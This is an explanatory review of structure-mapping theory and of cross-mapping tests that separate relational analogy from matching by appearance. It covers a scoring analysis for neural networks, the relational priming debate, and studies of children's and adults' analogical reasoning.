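# Cross-mapping tests of analogical mapping in learned representations

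## Analogy as a mapping between relational structures

An analogy compares two situations by the relations within them, much more than by what the things in them are like. Someone who compares an atom to the solar system means that in both, something light goes round something heavy, not that the nucleus is yellow or hot. Psychologists and computer scientists use analogies to test whether a mind or a machine can work with relations at all. One demanding test is the cross-mapping, an analogy in which objects that look alike play different roles, so that matching by appearance gives the wrong answer. Judging answers on this test requires an account of what the right answer would be.

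Most of this work takes its account of analogy from structure-mapping theory, proposed by the psychologist Dedre Gentner. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, argued that understanding an analogy means carrying a system of relations over from a familiar situation, the base, to a less familiar one, the target. Rival models have appeared since, but Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reports general agreement on the core idea that people line up similar relations and pair objects according to their roles in the structure the two situations share.

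### Objects, relations and roles

The theory describes a situation as a set of propositions about objects. An object is anything that people treat as a whole, so a rabbit, a rabbit's ear and a herd of rabbits can all be objects. An attribute describes a single object, as in YELLOW(sun), and a relation links two or more, as in REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun). The items in brackets are the predicate's arguments, and their number is its arity, which is one for YELLOW and two for REVOLVES-AROUND. A higher-order relation takes propositions as arguments. CAUSE is the usual example, since causes and effects are facts rather than objects.

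In this notation, a small part of what someone might know about the solar system looks like this:

- YELLOW(sun)
- HOTTER-THAN(sun, planet)
- ATTRACTS(sun, planet)
- MORE-MASSIVE-THAN(sun, planet)
- REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun)
- CAUSE[AND(ATTRACTS(sun, planet), MORE-MASSIVE-THAN(sun, planet)), REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun)]

The CAUSE line means that the attraction, together with the difference in mass, makes the planet go round the sun. A learner who has just met the hydrogen atom might know less:

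- ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron)
- MORE-MASSIVE-THAN(nucleus, electron)
- REVOLVES-AROUND(electron, nucleus)

Writing a situation in this notation involves choices that aren't visible in the result. LARGE(sun) looks like an attribute, but calling a star large means comparing it with other stars. Gentner counts something as a relation only if it holds between objects in the situation, so LARGER-THAN(sun, planet) is a relation, while "large for a star" is an attribute. The propositions represent how a person construes the situation, and another person could reasonably write a different list.

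Each place in a relation is a role. REVOLVES-AROUND has two roles, the body that orbits and the body at the centre. The object in a role is its filler, and binding is the record of which filler occupies which role. Binding is easy to overlook because written notation indicates it through the order of the arguments. Without that order, REVOLVES-AROUND, planet and sun could describe either a planet orbiting the sun or the sun orbiting a planet.

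Relations can also be written with explicit roles. In *Human-like generalization in a machine through predicate learning*, Doumas, Puebla and Martin (2018) give every predicate one argument and write a relation as a linked set of these predicates, so above(x, y) becomes higher(x) + lower(y). The planet's orbit would then be orbiter(planet) + centre(sun). The two notations have the same expressive power, but in this one the roles are separate items, and each must be bound to its filler.

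### Constraints on a mapping

A mapping is a set of correspondences, each pairing one element of the base with one element of the target. For the atom, the intended mapping pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron, and pairs the relations accordingly. A set of constraints determines these pairs, not anything about the objects themselves. Crouse, Nakos and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Analogical Matching*, trained a neural network to produce mappings of this kind. When they had the network estimate structural similarity, they replaced every object's name with a generic token, reasoning that the names are of no use there.

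One of these constraints is one-to-one correspondence, which allows each element at most one partner. If the sun maps to the nucleus, the planet cannot map to it too. Otherwise, REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun) would become REVOLVES-AROUND(nucleus, nucleus), which would mean that the nucleus orbits itself. Because the sun has eight planets and hydrogen has one electron, the constraint also requires letting "planet" stand for the whole group before the mapping can start. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, list this kind of grouping among the ways of reworking a representation to improve a match.

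Parallel connectivity requires matched relations to have matched arguments, place by place. Matching REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun) with REVOLVES-AROUND(electron, nucleus) therefore means matching planet with electron and sun with nucleus. This requirement brings binding into the theory. Suppose a learner instead matches the sun with the electron and the planet with the nucleus. This mapping is still one-to-one, but preserving REVOLVES-AROUND would require the nucleus to revolve around the electron, and preserving MORE-MASSIVE-THAN would require the electron to be more massive than the nucleus. ATTRACTS also fails on the lists above, although a fuller list would preserve it because the attraction is mutual.

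Matched relations must also be identical. ATTRACTS can match ATTRACTS but not REVOLVES-AROUND, even though both take two arguments. Relations count as identical if they express the same concept, even in different words. Gentner and Markman (1997), in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*, treat "travels slower than" and "moves slower than" as one relation. Gentner required identity to avoid a regress. If similar relations could match, one would have to explain their similarity by the similarity of their components, which would need the same kind of explanation, and so on. It is simpler to say that two relations are similar when some of their components are identical.

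Under this rule, HOTTER-THAN(sun, planet) has no match in the atom. But if we rewrite it as GREATER(TEMPERATURE(sun), TEMPERATURE(planet)), and rewrite the atom's difference in mass as GREATER(MASS(nucleus), MASS(electron)), the outer relations are identical. TEMPERATURE and MASS are functions here, expressions that return a quantity, and functions can differ under the theory when their match supports a match higher up. (Crouse and colleagues call the full rule tiered identicality.) So whether a match is legal can depend on how somebody chose to write down the same facts, which is an uncomfortable feature of hand-written representations. Doumas and colleagues raise a related complaint, that models with structured representations need a modeller to specify those representations before any learning starts.

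Several mappings may survive all of this, and systematicity decides between them. It is a preference and not a prohibition: a mapping that preserves a connected system of relations beats one that preserves the same number of unconnected relations. Gentner used it to explain why the difference in mass carries over to the atom and the difference in temperature does not. The mechanical facts about the sun and a planet hang together in one set of equations,

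F = G·mₛ·mₚ / R² = mₚ·aₚ = mₛ·aₛ

where F is the gravitational force, G the gravitational constant, mₛ and mₚ the masses of sun and planet, R the distance between them, and aₛ and aₚ their radial accelerations. If the attraction weakens, the distance grows. If the planet becomes the heavier body, the sun goes round the planet. Temperature appears nowhere, so one could change it and leave everything else as it was. The atom obeys equations of the same form, with electric charges in place of the masses in the force law.

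In *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989) ran this example on a program of the same name, which builds the consistent mappings between two descriptions and scores each for its structure. The standard mapping scored 6.03. A mapping with the same pairs of objects, but with the sun's higher temperature matched to the nucleus's greater mass, scored 4.04. A reversed mapping, with the sun's mass matched to the electron's mass, scored 1.87. The scores depend on weights that the researchers chose. In their early trials the ranking did not seem very sensitive to those weights, though they had not studied this systematically. They also point out that the best mapping depends on the target as well as the base, so if the target were a home heating system, temperature would be the property to map.

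The preference depends only on how deeply the propositions nest, not on their subject matter. Gentner intended this, because a rule to map whatever is "appropriate" would be vague and could not account for analogies that convey something inappropriate. Causal knowledge tends to nest more deeply than plain description, so a preference for depth usually selects it anyway.

Petersen and colleagues describe an alternative view, from Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard, that treats one-to-one correspondence as a pressure that a good mapping satisfies as far as it can, rather than as a rule. The other pressures are similarity of meaning between the elements and the purpose of the comparison. If resemblance between objects legitimately counts for something, then a person or program that pairs two lookalikes has given resemblance too much weight, but may still have detected the relations.

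### How an inference follows

The atom's list has no CAUSE line. Once the mapping is in place, the learner can supply one. The solar system's CAUSE proposition has three parts, and all three already have partners in the atom. Put "nucleus" for "sun" and "electron" for "planet" throughout, and the result is

CAUSE[AND(ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron), MORE-MASSIVE-THAN(nucleus, electron)), REVOLVES-AROUND(electron, nucleus)]

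This is a candidate inference, a statement about the target that the base and the mapping together suggest. The same substitution could turn HOTTER-THAN(sun, planet) into the claim that the nucleus is hotter than its electron. But the HOTTER-THAN relation isn't connected to anything in the matched system, so the theory gives no reason to project it.

A candidate inference is a guess and may be wrong. Planets have elliptical orbits but, as Petersen and colleagues note, electrons do not, so a learner who inferred elliptical orbits for electrons from the comparison would be mistaken. In Gentner's account, people check that an inference is structurally consistent, that it does not contradict what they already know about the target and, if they have a goal, that it is relevant to that goal.

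There is evidence that people infer in this selective way. Gentner and Markman describe an experiment by Catherine Clement and Gentner in which participants read pairs of analogous stories. The base story contained two key facts, each with its own cause. The target story contained neither fact but had a counterpart to one of the causes. When participants predicted something new about the target, they chose the fact with the matching cause more than twice as often as the other. Both facts were equally available in the base story, but only one was connected to a cause that had a counterpart in the target.

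### Analogy, literal similarity and mere appearance

An influential older account of similarity does without any of this machinery. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, treated each object as a set of features and similarity as a matter of weighing the shared features against the others. In Tversky's contrast model, the similarity of object a to object b is

S(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A)

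where A and B are the two sets of features, f measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights that are never negative. The term A ∩ B covers what the objects share, A − B what only a has, and B − A what only b has. With letters of the alphabet the idea is plain: E is more like F than like I, because E and F have more strokes in common.

Gentner argued that counting features works reasonably well for ordinary likeness but badly for analogies. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something, and the comparison gets no better if both happen to be cylindrical. Likewise, the analogy 3:6::2:4 is no better than 3:6::200:400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

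A feature can record that an object plays a certain role in a relation without identifying the other object involved. Features can be abstract, and Tversky allowed that what we know about an object includes its relations to other objects, so a planet and an electron could share the feature "orbits something". But Io and the Moon also share that feature, and Jupiter and the Earth both have the feature "has something in orbit around it". Those features alone do not determine which moon belongs to which planet.

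Separating attributes from relations gives Gentner a way to sort comparisons by what the two sides share:

| Kind of comparison | Shared attributes | Shared relations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | Many | Many | A star system in Andromeda and our own |
| Analogy | Few | Many | A hydrogen atom and the solar system |
| Abstraction | Few | Many | A hydrogen atom and the general idea of bodies held by a central force |
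| Mere appearance | Many | Few | A sunflower and the sun |
| Anomaly | Few | Few | Coffee and the solar system |

An abstraction differs from an analogy in that its base has hardly any attributes for the mapping to omit. Analogy and literal similarity differ in degree, and the more attributes two relationally similar situations share, the more literal their similarity is.

Literal similarity is a poor test of relational thinking because matching by relations and matching by attributes give the same answer. Someone who pairs the Andromeda star with our sun may have noticed that both are at the centre of a system of planets, or only that both are yellow.

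### Roles in a learned representation

A person wrote out all the propositions above, including their roles and bindings. A neural network instead has a learned representation, an internal code, usually long lists of numbers, that it acquires from data. This code may not represent roles separately from the objects that fill them.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, looked for representations of roles in four language models, all now old and the largest with 8 billion parameters. "The tiger punched the panther" and "the panther punched the tiger" have the same words and grammar but opposite roles. "The panther was punched by the tiger" has different grammar but the same roles as the first sentence. In all four models, the overall similarity between sentence representations followed grammar rather than roles, unlike human similarity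 judgments. Yet some attention heads, the components that move information between words, captured the roles robustly. A network can evidently encode roles in some of its components even when they have little influence on its overall representation. The question for any learned representation is therefore whether it tracks who plays which role separately from what the objects are like.

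## Why cross-mappings tell relational processing from feature matching

Suppose that cat 1 chases mouse 1 in one scene, and mouse 2 chases cat 2 in another. Cat 1 looks more like cat 2 but has the same role as mouse 2, because both are chasing. In structure-mapping theory, cat 1 therefore corresponds to mouse 2, and mouse 1 to cat 2.

This is a cross-mapping because featural similarity, or how much two objects' own properties overlap, gives different correspondences than shared roles do. Matching by roles pairs cat 1 with mouse 2, while matching by features pairs it with cat 2. In a literal similarity, both methods would give the same correspondences.

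### Three kinds of item

Cross-mapped items are most useful alongside two other kinds. Keep the first scene, in which cat 1 chases mouse 1, and vary the second:

- In a consistent item, cat 2 chases mouse 2, so similar objects have the same roles.
- In a neutral item, a police car chases a van, and neither vehicle is much like a cat or a mouse.
- In a cross-mapped item, mouse 2 chases cat 2, so similar objects have swapped roles.

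If a system gets the consistent items right and the cross-mapped ones wrong, unfamiliar animals or a difficult relation can't be the reason, since both kinds of item contain the same animals and the same relation.

With two objects on each side and one-to-one correspondence, there are only two complete mappings, so a guesser is right half the time. A relational mapper pairs chaser with chaser and quarry with quarry, whatever they look like. A pure feature matcher adds up the resemblances and takes the mapping with the larger total. If s stands for the similarity of two objects, it pairs cat with cat and mouse with mouse whenever

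s(cat 1, cat 2) + s(mouse 1, mouse 2) > s(cat 1, mouse 2) + s(mouse 1, cat 2)

The inequality doesn't include roles, so the matcher gives the same answer regardless of who is chasing whom. It is right on every consistent item and wrong on every cross-mapped one. On neutral items, the two totals may be close, or the van may happen to be slightly more like a cat. This doesn't bias the results if the test also includes the item in which the van chases the police car, because the matcher gives the same pairing for both items and is right on only one.

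| Process | Consistent | Neutral | Cross-mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure feature matcher | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Relational mapper | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Guesser | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The score in any single column can be misleading. A score of 50% on cross-mapped items could come from a system that guesses, or from one that follows roles half the time and matches by appearance the other half. The second system would score 100%, 75% and 50% across the table. Even a perfect score on cross-mapped items doesn't show that a system uses the relation, because one that only avoids lookalikes would score 0%, 50% and 100%. A network could learn to do this if all its training items were cross-mapped.

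A little algebra shows how the columns work together. Suppose a system follows roles on a fraction r of the items, follows features on a fraction f, and guesses on the rest, and that these fractions are the same for every kind of item. Its expected scores are then

consistent = r + f + (1 − r − f)/2

neutral = r + (1 − r)/2

cross-mapped = r + (1 − r − f)/2

Subtracting the cross-mapped score from the consistent score gives f. Adding the two scores and subtracting 1 gives r. For example, a system that scores 90% on consistent items and 30% on cross-mapped ones follows features on 60% of items, follows roles on 20%, and guesses on the remaining 20%. Its neutral score should be 60%, halfway between the other two.

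If the neutral score isn't halfway between the consistent and cross-mapped scores, the system does not work by switching between relational processing and feature matching in fixed proportions. For example, a system might detect the roles in every item but give resemblance more weight. It scores 100% on neutral items, where little opposes the roles, and 0% on cross-mapped items, where resemblance outweighs them. Holyoak and Thagard's view allows for such a system. It scores the same as a pure feature matcher on consistent and cross-mapped items, so only the neutral items distinguish the two.

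A score well below chance on cross-mapped items is more informative than a score at chance. A system at 50% may have failed to detect the objects, lost them during processing, or misinterpreted the task completely, but none of these failures would make it wrong nearly every time. A guesser gets two or fewer of 20 two-object items right only about once in 5,000 tests, so a system that scores 10% has almost certainly detected the objects and matched them systematically, probably by resemblance. It may also have treated "corresponds to" as "looks the same as", so the wording of the instructions matters. With three objects, a guess at the full mapping is right one time in six, and a wrong answer need not be a feature match.

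### What an unordered set of concepts leaves out

A scene can be represented simply as the set of concepts in it. "Cat chases mouse" becomes {cat, chases, mouse}, and "mouse chases cat" becomes {mouse, chases, cat}, which is the same set. No mapper can tell the two scenes apart from these inputs. The same problem arises if the system represents each concept as a list of numbers and adds the lists, because cat + chases + mouse gives the same total in any order.

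Losing this information is more harmful than information loss usually is, because the two sets match perfectly when cat is paired with cat and mouse with mouse. A mapper that looks for the best match should therefore choose that wrong pairing. A system with this representation should score about 0% on cross-mapped items and 100% on consistent ones.

Adding the roles as further concepts doesn't help, since {cat, mouse, chaser, quarry} describes both scenes equally well. The set also needs the bindings:

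- Cat chases mouse: {chaser+cat, quarry+mouse}
- Mouse chases cat: {chaser+mouse, quarry+cat}

These sets are still unordered, but they differ. A mapper can pair the two elements that contain "chaser" and so match the cat in one scene to the mouse in the other.

A mapper can pair animals by role only if the role is recognisable in the code for each animal and its role. Suppose a network has one code for a cat that chases and an unrelated code for a mouse that chases. It would distinguish the two scenes perfectly, but a mapper would have no basis for pairing the animals because nothing in the codes would indicate that both are chasers.

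Doumas and colleagues solve this with timing in DORA (Discovery of Relations by Analogy), a neural network model that learns relations by comparing objects. DORA binds a role to its filler by making their units fire one directly after the other. In a network of this kind, the units for "cat chases mouse" would fire in the order chaser, cat, quarry, mouse. For "mouse chases cat", the same units would fire in the order chaser, mouse, quarry, cat. Because the same units are active in both cases, only their timing shows which object fills which role.

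A network could also encode roles by position, with one bank of units representing whichever animal is chasing and another representing whichever is being chased.

### The dispute over relational priming

Some researchers doubt that analogy requires explicit bindings or a mapping step that uses them. Blank (1997), in *Learning to See Analogies*, trained a network called Analogator on solved analogy problems, with no built-in mapping procedure. One of its tasks was to find corresponding parts in two drawings of a letter. Two drawings of an A can share many pixels that belong to different parts in each drawing, so the task resembles a cross-mapping. Analogator learned to solve new problems, although in one version it sometimes confused a part of the letter with a similar-looking piece of another part.

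*Analogy as relational priming* (Leech, Mareschal and Cooper, 2008) proposes that analogy in children begins with priming, in which recent exposure to something makes related processing easier. On this account, seeing "puppy" and "dog" primes the relation "offspring", which then biases "kitten" towards "cat", without the child first having to match the puppy to the kitten. Leech and colleagues cite an experiment by Ripoll and colleagues in which cross-mapping slowed people down when they had to state the correspondences, but not when they only had to transfer an inference. That suggests people can transfer knowledge without completing a mapping. In a commentary published with the article, Anthony Greene objected that the participants knew they were solving analogies and could still have been reasoning deliberately.

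The theory treats a relation as a transformation that turns one thing into another. In the main simulation, each transformation was a list of numbers, T, that the researchers added to an object:

cut apple = apple + T

cut bread = bread + T

The network received objects before and after a change, together with a causal agent such as a knife, but never T itself. To test it, the researchers presented an apple and a cut apple without the knife, and the network settled into a state consistent with cutting. When they then presented bread, the activity left over from the first pair biased the network towards cut bread. After 5,000 epochs (rounds of training), it solved nearly all of the 360 possible analogies, though it had never been trained on one.

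Leech and colleagues also tested a smaller version of the network on a cross-mapping, in which one object after its transformation was identical to another object before its own. A similar problem in numbers is 3:5::5:?, where applying the relation "add 2" gives 7 and matching by appearance gives 5. Across 20 networks, performance on ordinary analogies was close to 100% after about 6,400 epochs. No network solved the cross-mapped item before about 9,900 epochs, but almost all did by 15,000.

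For about 3,500 epochs, the networks would have looked fully competent on a test of only ordinary items. This is good evidence that tests should include cross-mappings. It is weaker evidence about why cross-mappings are hard, because each network had only one cross-mapped item, and an item's difficulty also depends on how easily the network learns that item's transformation.

The result also shows that priming can succeed on cross-mappings, so critics' better objections concern what the network's success depended on. Keith Holyoak and John Hummel argued that it had learned a chain of associations in which apple and sliced apple lead to knife, then knife and bread lead to sliced bread. The network did not represent causes or effects as such. The researchers supplied the roles by choosing which bank of units would receive each object. Holyoak and Hummel suggested, but did not run, a test that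 reversed the item to sliced apple : apple :: sliced bread : ?. They expected the network to fail because it had never received a sliced apple in the "before" bank.

Fintan Costello's objection is mathematical, and it applies directly to the cat and the mouse. Suppose that chasing is a transformation T that takes the chaser to the quarry, and that the two cats are identical, as are the two mice. The two scenes then require

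mouse = cat + T

cat = mouse + T

Substituting the first equation into the second gives cat = cat + 2T, so T must be zero and can only turn a cat into the same cat. If the animals are only similar, not identical, T must still be small, although the difference between a cat and a mouse is large. Costello's own example was "threatens", since two countries can threaten each other.

The networks avoided this problem because their cross-mapping was only half a swap. Going from 3 to 5 and from 5 to 7 both mean adding 2, whereas a full swap, from 3 to 5 and from 5 back to 3, would need opposite transformations. Passing the easier item therefore doesn't show that the network could handle the cat and the mouse. Costello's argument applies only to transformations that work by addition, though. In a later simulation, which compared the 1991 Gulf War with the Second World War, Leech and colleagues gave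 each relation its own pattern in a separate layer. A network like that might learn a relation in both directions, but their training facts included no relation that ran both ways between the same two objects.

Zachary Estes and Lara Jones, who were sympathetic to the theory, raised a related difficulty. Given wind : erosion :: smoke : ?, priming the causal relation doesn't determine whether the answer is "cough", which smoke causes, or "fire", which causes smoke. They suggested storing two transformations for each relation, one for each direction. That would work, but the theory would lose some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

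Leech and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism in the article. They argued that the architecture has no built-in roles, because any bank of units can learn to represent an agent or a thing acted upon. The same network could learn that a knife cuts an apple and that a knife can itself break. This is a fair reply to the charge that the banks have fixed roles, but it doesn't fully answer Holyoak and Hummel, since somebody still has to put each object in a suitable bank when presenting a problem.

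They also accepted that people sometimes work out explicit correspondences, which they regarded as a deliberate skill that develops later and involves applying priming repeatedly to different parts of a situation. For relations with three arguments, such as "John gives Mary the book", they proposed splitting the relation into GIVER(event, John), GIVEE(event, Mary) and GIVEN(event, book). They did not build this into the network, but it looks like a substantial concession because it names each role and attaches it to a filler, which is very close to what their critics wanted.

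The remaining dispute is mostly about where bindings come from and what form they take. A network that handles the full swap must have some way of recording who is chasing whom, even if no part of it resembles a written proposition.

### What a pass leaves open

If a system scores near 100% on all three kinds of item, its answers depend on roles, so it must have access to information about who fills which role. The scores don't show whether that information is in the timing of the units, their position, or the way somebody formatted the input.

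An object's role could even be among its features. Suppose the code for each animal includes "is chasing something" or "is running from something", and the mapper weights these features heavily. It would pair cat 1 with mouse 2 and pass by comparing features alone. So "feature" in "feature matcher" has to mean a property that an object keeps when its role changes. Role features can't match each chaser to the animal it chases when there are two chases at once, just as they couldn't match moons to planets. But a cross-mapping with a single relation doesn't reveal that weakness.

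Leonidas Doumas and Lindsey Richland made a similar point about combining relations. They asked how a priming network would find the correspondences if x kicks y and y kicks z in one situation, while a hits b and b hits c in the other. Because y both kicks and is kicked, finding its counterpart requires using the two relations together.

Alexander Petrov drew on animal research to warn more generally that a correct answer alone doesn't show which method produced it. Pigeons and rats can make transitive inferences, such as working out that A outranks C when A outranks B and B outranks C. People can make these inferences with or without verbal reasoning, and the animals presumably make them without it.

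## How children and adults perform on cross-mappings

Young children often compare things by appearance, while older children and adults compare them by role. When researchers asked how a tape recorder is like a camera, six-year-olds gave answers such as "both are metal and black", while nine-year-olds and adults mostly said that both can record something for later. *Two Forces in the Development of Relational Similarity* (Gentner, Rattermann and colleagues, 1995) gives this as an example of the relational shift, a change with age from matching objects to matching relations. Gentner and Rattermann (1991) surveyed such studies and concluded that the shift happens at different ages in different domains. Cross-mappings are a good way to measure the shift.

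### Acting out a story with new characters

The name "cross-mapping" comes from an experiment with toy animals. Gentner and Toupin (1985), in *Systematicity and Surface Similarity in the Development of Analogy*, tested 72 children in Cambridge, Massachusetts, half aged four to six and half aged eight to ten. Each child acted out a story, was corrected until they got it right, and then acted it out again with three new animals.

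In one story, a jealous cat is friends with a walrus and comes home to find the walrus playing with a seagull. The cat jumps angrily into the seagull's wagon, the wagon rolls down a hill, and the seagull comes to the rescue. In the second performance, every new animal resembles an old one that had a different role. A seal, which looks like the walrus, plays the cat's part; a penguin, which looks like the seagull, plays the walrus's; and a dog, which looks like the cat, plays the seagull's. The experimenter read a new opening that introduced the seal and the penguin in their parts, and the child had to work out the rest.

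Each child acted out three of these cross-mapped stories, three consistent stories, in which the lookalikes kept their roles, and three neutral stories, in which the new animals resembled none of the old ones. Gentner and Toupin divided each story into six main events and counted an event as wrong if any animal in it was wrong. Both age groups did best on the consistent stories and worst on the cross-mapped ones. The children got nearly all the events in the consistent stories right, so they had not simply forgotten the plot.

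Half of the children heard versions with a clearer causal structure, which described the cat as jealous rather than strong and ended with a moral about the trouble jealousy causes. The older children did significantly better with these versions, but only on the cross-mapped stories, where their performance was nearly perfect. Some corrected themselves aloud with remarks like "No, wait, it's the greedy one who got stuck in the well". The younger children gained no significant benefit. However, the difference in benefit between the age groups was not significant, and Gentner and Toupin accept that the clearer structure may have helped both.

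The scores show that misleading lookalikes caused mistakes, but not how often a child who made a mistake gave an animal the part its lookalike had played, because any wrong animal counted the same.

### The hidden-sticker task

Experimenters can record feature matches directly with a game for preschoolers. *The Effects of Familiar Labels on Young Children's Performance* (Rattermann, Gentner and DeLoache, 1990) describes a version in which the experimenter and the child each have three objects in a row, in order of size. The experimenter shows the child which of her own objects has a sticker under it, and the child looks for a second sticker in the child's row. The second sticker is always under the object with the same relative size and position.

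The objects' sizes create the cross-mapping. If the experimenter's objects are sizes 1, 2 and 3, the child's are sizes 2, 3 and 4. When the experimenter reveals a sticker under her middle object (size 2), the child should look under the middle object in their own row (size 3). But the child's smallest object is identical to the one the experimenter has just lifted.

Some children played with sparse objects, such as clay pots or plain blue boxes, and others with rich ones, such as a pot of bright silk flowers, a toy house, a mug and a toy car. Gentner and colleagues report results for groups of twelve children. Separate groups did the consistent version, in which identical objects had the same role. Guessing gives the right answer about 33% of the time.

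| Age | Cross-mapped, rich | Cross-mapped, sparse | Consistent, rich | Consistent, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 54% | 85% | 55% |
| 4 | 38% | 62% | 89% | 94% |
| 5 | 68% | 95% | Not tested | Not tested |

Rich objects made the cross-mapping harder at every age. Tversky's contrast model predicts this because two identical toy houses share more features than two identical clay pots, so matching them competes more strongly with the relational match.

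The three-year-olds' results are less simple than the usual story about children and appearances. With sparse objects, they scored practically the same on cross-mapped and consistent items. They chose the identical object on 23% of the cross-mapped trials, which is less often than a guesser would if there were always one to choose. So there is little sign that appearance misled them here. They seem not to have grasped the rule well in the first place. With rich objects, the gap between consistent and cross-mapped items was 53 percentage points, and appearance clearly mattered. Even then they chose the identical object only 42% of the time, whereas a pure feature matcher would choose it whenever there was one. (The experimenter's smallest object has no twin in the child's row, so if some stickers were under it, these rates understate the pull of appearance.)

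Adults averaged 87% on the cross-mapped task and did about equally well with rich and simple objects. The five-year-olds given sparse objects did at least as well as the adults.

The task has a weakness that matters for testing machines. Rattermann and colleagues note that relative size and position always agreed, so the middle-sized object was also in the middle. A child who ignored size and looked in the same place in the row would have found every sticker. The children also saw the right answer after each trial, so they could learn the rule as they went.

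### Scenes with and without a lookalike

Richland, Morrison and Holyoak (2006), in *Children's Development of Analogical Reasoning*, used pairs of pictures that show the same relation. In one pair, a boy reaches for a cookie in the top picture and a dog reaches for a bone in the bottom picture. An arrow points to the boy, and the child being tested has to find the corresponding object in the bottom picture. Half of the items add a lookalike to the bottom picture, here a second boy standing still. Half show two linked relations, such as a mother reaching for the boy who is reaching for the cookie.

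The children were aged 3–4, 6–7, 9–11 and 13–14. In the two youngest groups, accuracy fell when an item had a lookalike and when it had a second relation. Among the 13–14-year-olds, only the second relation affected accuracy. When an item had both, the most common mistake was choosing the lookalike.

*Young Children's Analogical Reasoning across Cultures* (Richland, Chan and colleagues, 2010) reports results for about 60 three- and four-year-olds in Hong Kong and 58 in the United States, including 20 from the earlier study. Each child saw 20 pairs of pictures. On average, the children were right 58% of the time without a lookalike and 40% with one. With five or six objects to choose from, guessing would be right 19% of the time.

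These scenes are a less strict test than the stories or the stickers. The second boy is not reaching for anything, so a child could reject him just by noticing which objects are involved in the reaching, without registering which one is the reacher. Detecting a failure of binding requires looking at how often children choose the bone, which is part of the right relation but has the wrong role.

### When adults choose the lookalike

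Adults also match by appearance when the task allows it. Gentner and colleagues describe experiments in which Arthur Markman and Gentner showed adults pairs of pictures, each with a row of shapes that decreased in size. The middle circle in the first picture had the same role as the middle circle in the second, but was the same size as a different circle there. When the experimenter pointed to the middle circle in the first picture and asked which object in the second went with it best, most people chose the circle of the same size.

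Other participants first rated how similar the two pictures in each pair were. They were significantly more likely to choose the circle in the same role, apparently because judging the whole pictures had led them to line up the two rows. Rating the pictures had less effect with richer objects, such as globes, scales and faces, which people still tended to choose by appearance.

The Structure-Mapping Engine produced the same pattern when the researchers ran it in a mode that counts attributes as well as relations. It scored the relational mapping higher than the best object-based mapping when the objects were simple shapes (16.50 versus 11.50), but lower when the objects were richer.

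Lookalikes can also interfere when adults apply a solution they have learned. For example, someone might learn a probability formula from a problem in which mechanics choose cars, then try to use it on one in which car owners choose mechanics. Putting the number of cars in the same place in the formula would give the wrong answer. Gentner and Toupin cite work by Brian Ross and by Stephen Reed as evidence that adults transfer a solution more accurately when similar objects correspond. In Gentner and Toupin's own preliminary results, adults took longer to retell cross-mapped stories without the extra causal structure.

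### Why children make these errors

Gentner and colleagues think children struggle with cross-mappings mostly because they lack knowledge of the relations. To test this, they taught 24 three-year-olds to call the objects in a row Daddy, Mommy and Baby, using families of toy penguins and bears. On the sticker task, these children scored 89% with sparse objects and 79% with rich ones, compared with 54% and 32% for three-year-olds without the labels. Nonsense names such as "jiggy" and "fantan" didn't help, so having a name for each object was not enough. However, the training included practice on cross-mapped penguins, which may account for some of the gain.

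A short lesson is unlikely to have enlarged a child's working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once and use them, so the researchers took the result as evidence that the children's knowledge had changed. They also showed that the Structure-Mapping Engine could reproduce the difference between older and younger children with its procedure unchanged. When the description of each row included a higher-order relation for the steady change in size, the program ranked the relational mapping above the object match for both kinds of object. Without that relation, it ranked the object match higher for the rich objects. Doumas, Puebla and colleagues (2022) report in *A Theory of Relation Learning and Cross-Domain Generalization* that DORA's progress in learning relations also closely follows children's.

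The psychologist Graeme Halford puts more weight on working memory. He argues that children can process a relation between two objects from about the age of two, but not one among three until about five. The success of the labels doesn't refute this, because a familiar word might let a child remember a whole pattern as one item. Morrison, Doumas and Richland (2011) similarly argue in *A Computational Account of Children's Analogical Reasoning* that adding a higher-order relation to the simulations gives the Structure-Mapping Engine more to process, which the program can easily handle but a small child might not.

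Experiments with adults show that limited working memory can produce feature matches even when people know the relations. Morrison and colleagues cite a study by Waltz and colleagues in which a memory load shifted adults from relational matches towards object matches. But working memory cannot fully explain children's results on the scenes, because adding a lookalike made the scenes harder without adding a relation.

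Another possibility is that children notice the relation but cannot inhibit the more obvious answer. Richland, Morrison and Holyoak favoured this explanation because even the youngest children could identify the relations in the pictures. Thibaut, French and Vezneva (2010), in *The development of analogy making in children*, also attributed children's errors to immature executive functions, the processes that control attention and behaviour. They varied the number and kind of distractors in picture analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D".

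Morrison and colleagues tested the inhibition account with LISA, a neural network model of analogy from which DORA was developed. They changed only the strength of inhibition between units and accounted for 97% of the variance in children's scores across ages and kinds of item, though they set the inhibition separately for each age group. Their simulation shows that weak inhibition could cause the errors, much as the Structure-Mapping Engine shows that missing knowledge could. *Analogical reasoning and working memory*, a Durham University thesis that reused Richland's pictures, found that IQ was related to relational answers even after accounting for working memory capacity.

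Children may also be able to match by role but expect the objects to matter instead. Kroupin and Carey (2022) argue that two groups can differ in relational reasoning because of what they have learned, without differing in capacity. Such an expectation should change with the setting, and there is evidence that it does. In *Transformations and transfer*, Goddu, Lombrozo and Gopnik (2019) ran four experiments with 168 three- and four-year-olds and found that they were surprisingly good at matching relations when the task was about causes and effects.

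### Evidence from China and the United States

Comparing countries can help separate some of these explanations. Caregivers in East Asia seem to talk to small children more about actions and interactions, and American caregivers more about objects. Richland, Chan and colleagues therefore expected children in Hong Kong to have more practice with relations. The Hong Kong children outperformed the Americans on scenes with two relations, but not on scenes with one. A lookalike reduced accuracy by about the same amount in both groups.

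The researchers concluded that experience helps with complex relations, while resisting lookalikes depends more on maturing executive functions. I expect a defender of the knowledge account to reply that the researchers inferred the Hong Kong children's greater experience from other studies and did not measure it in these children.

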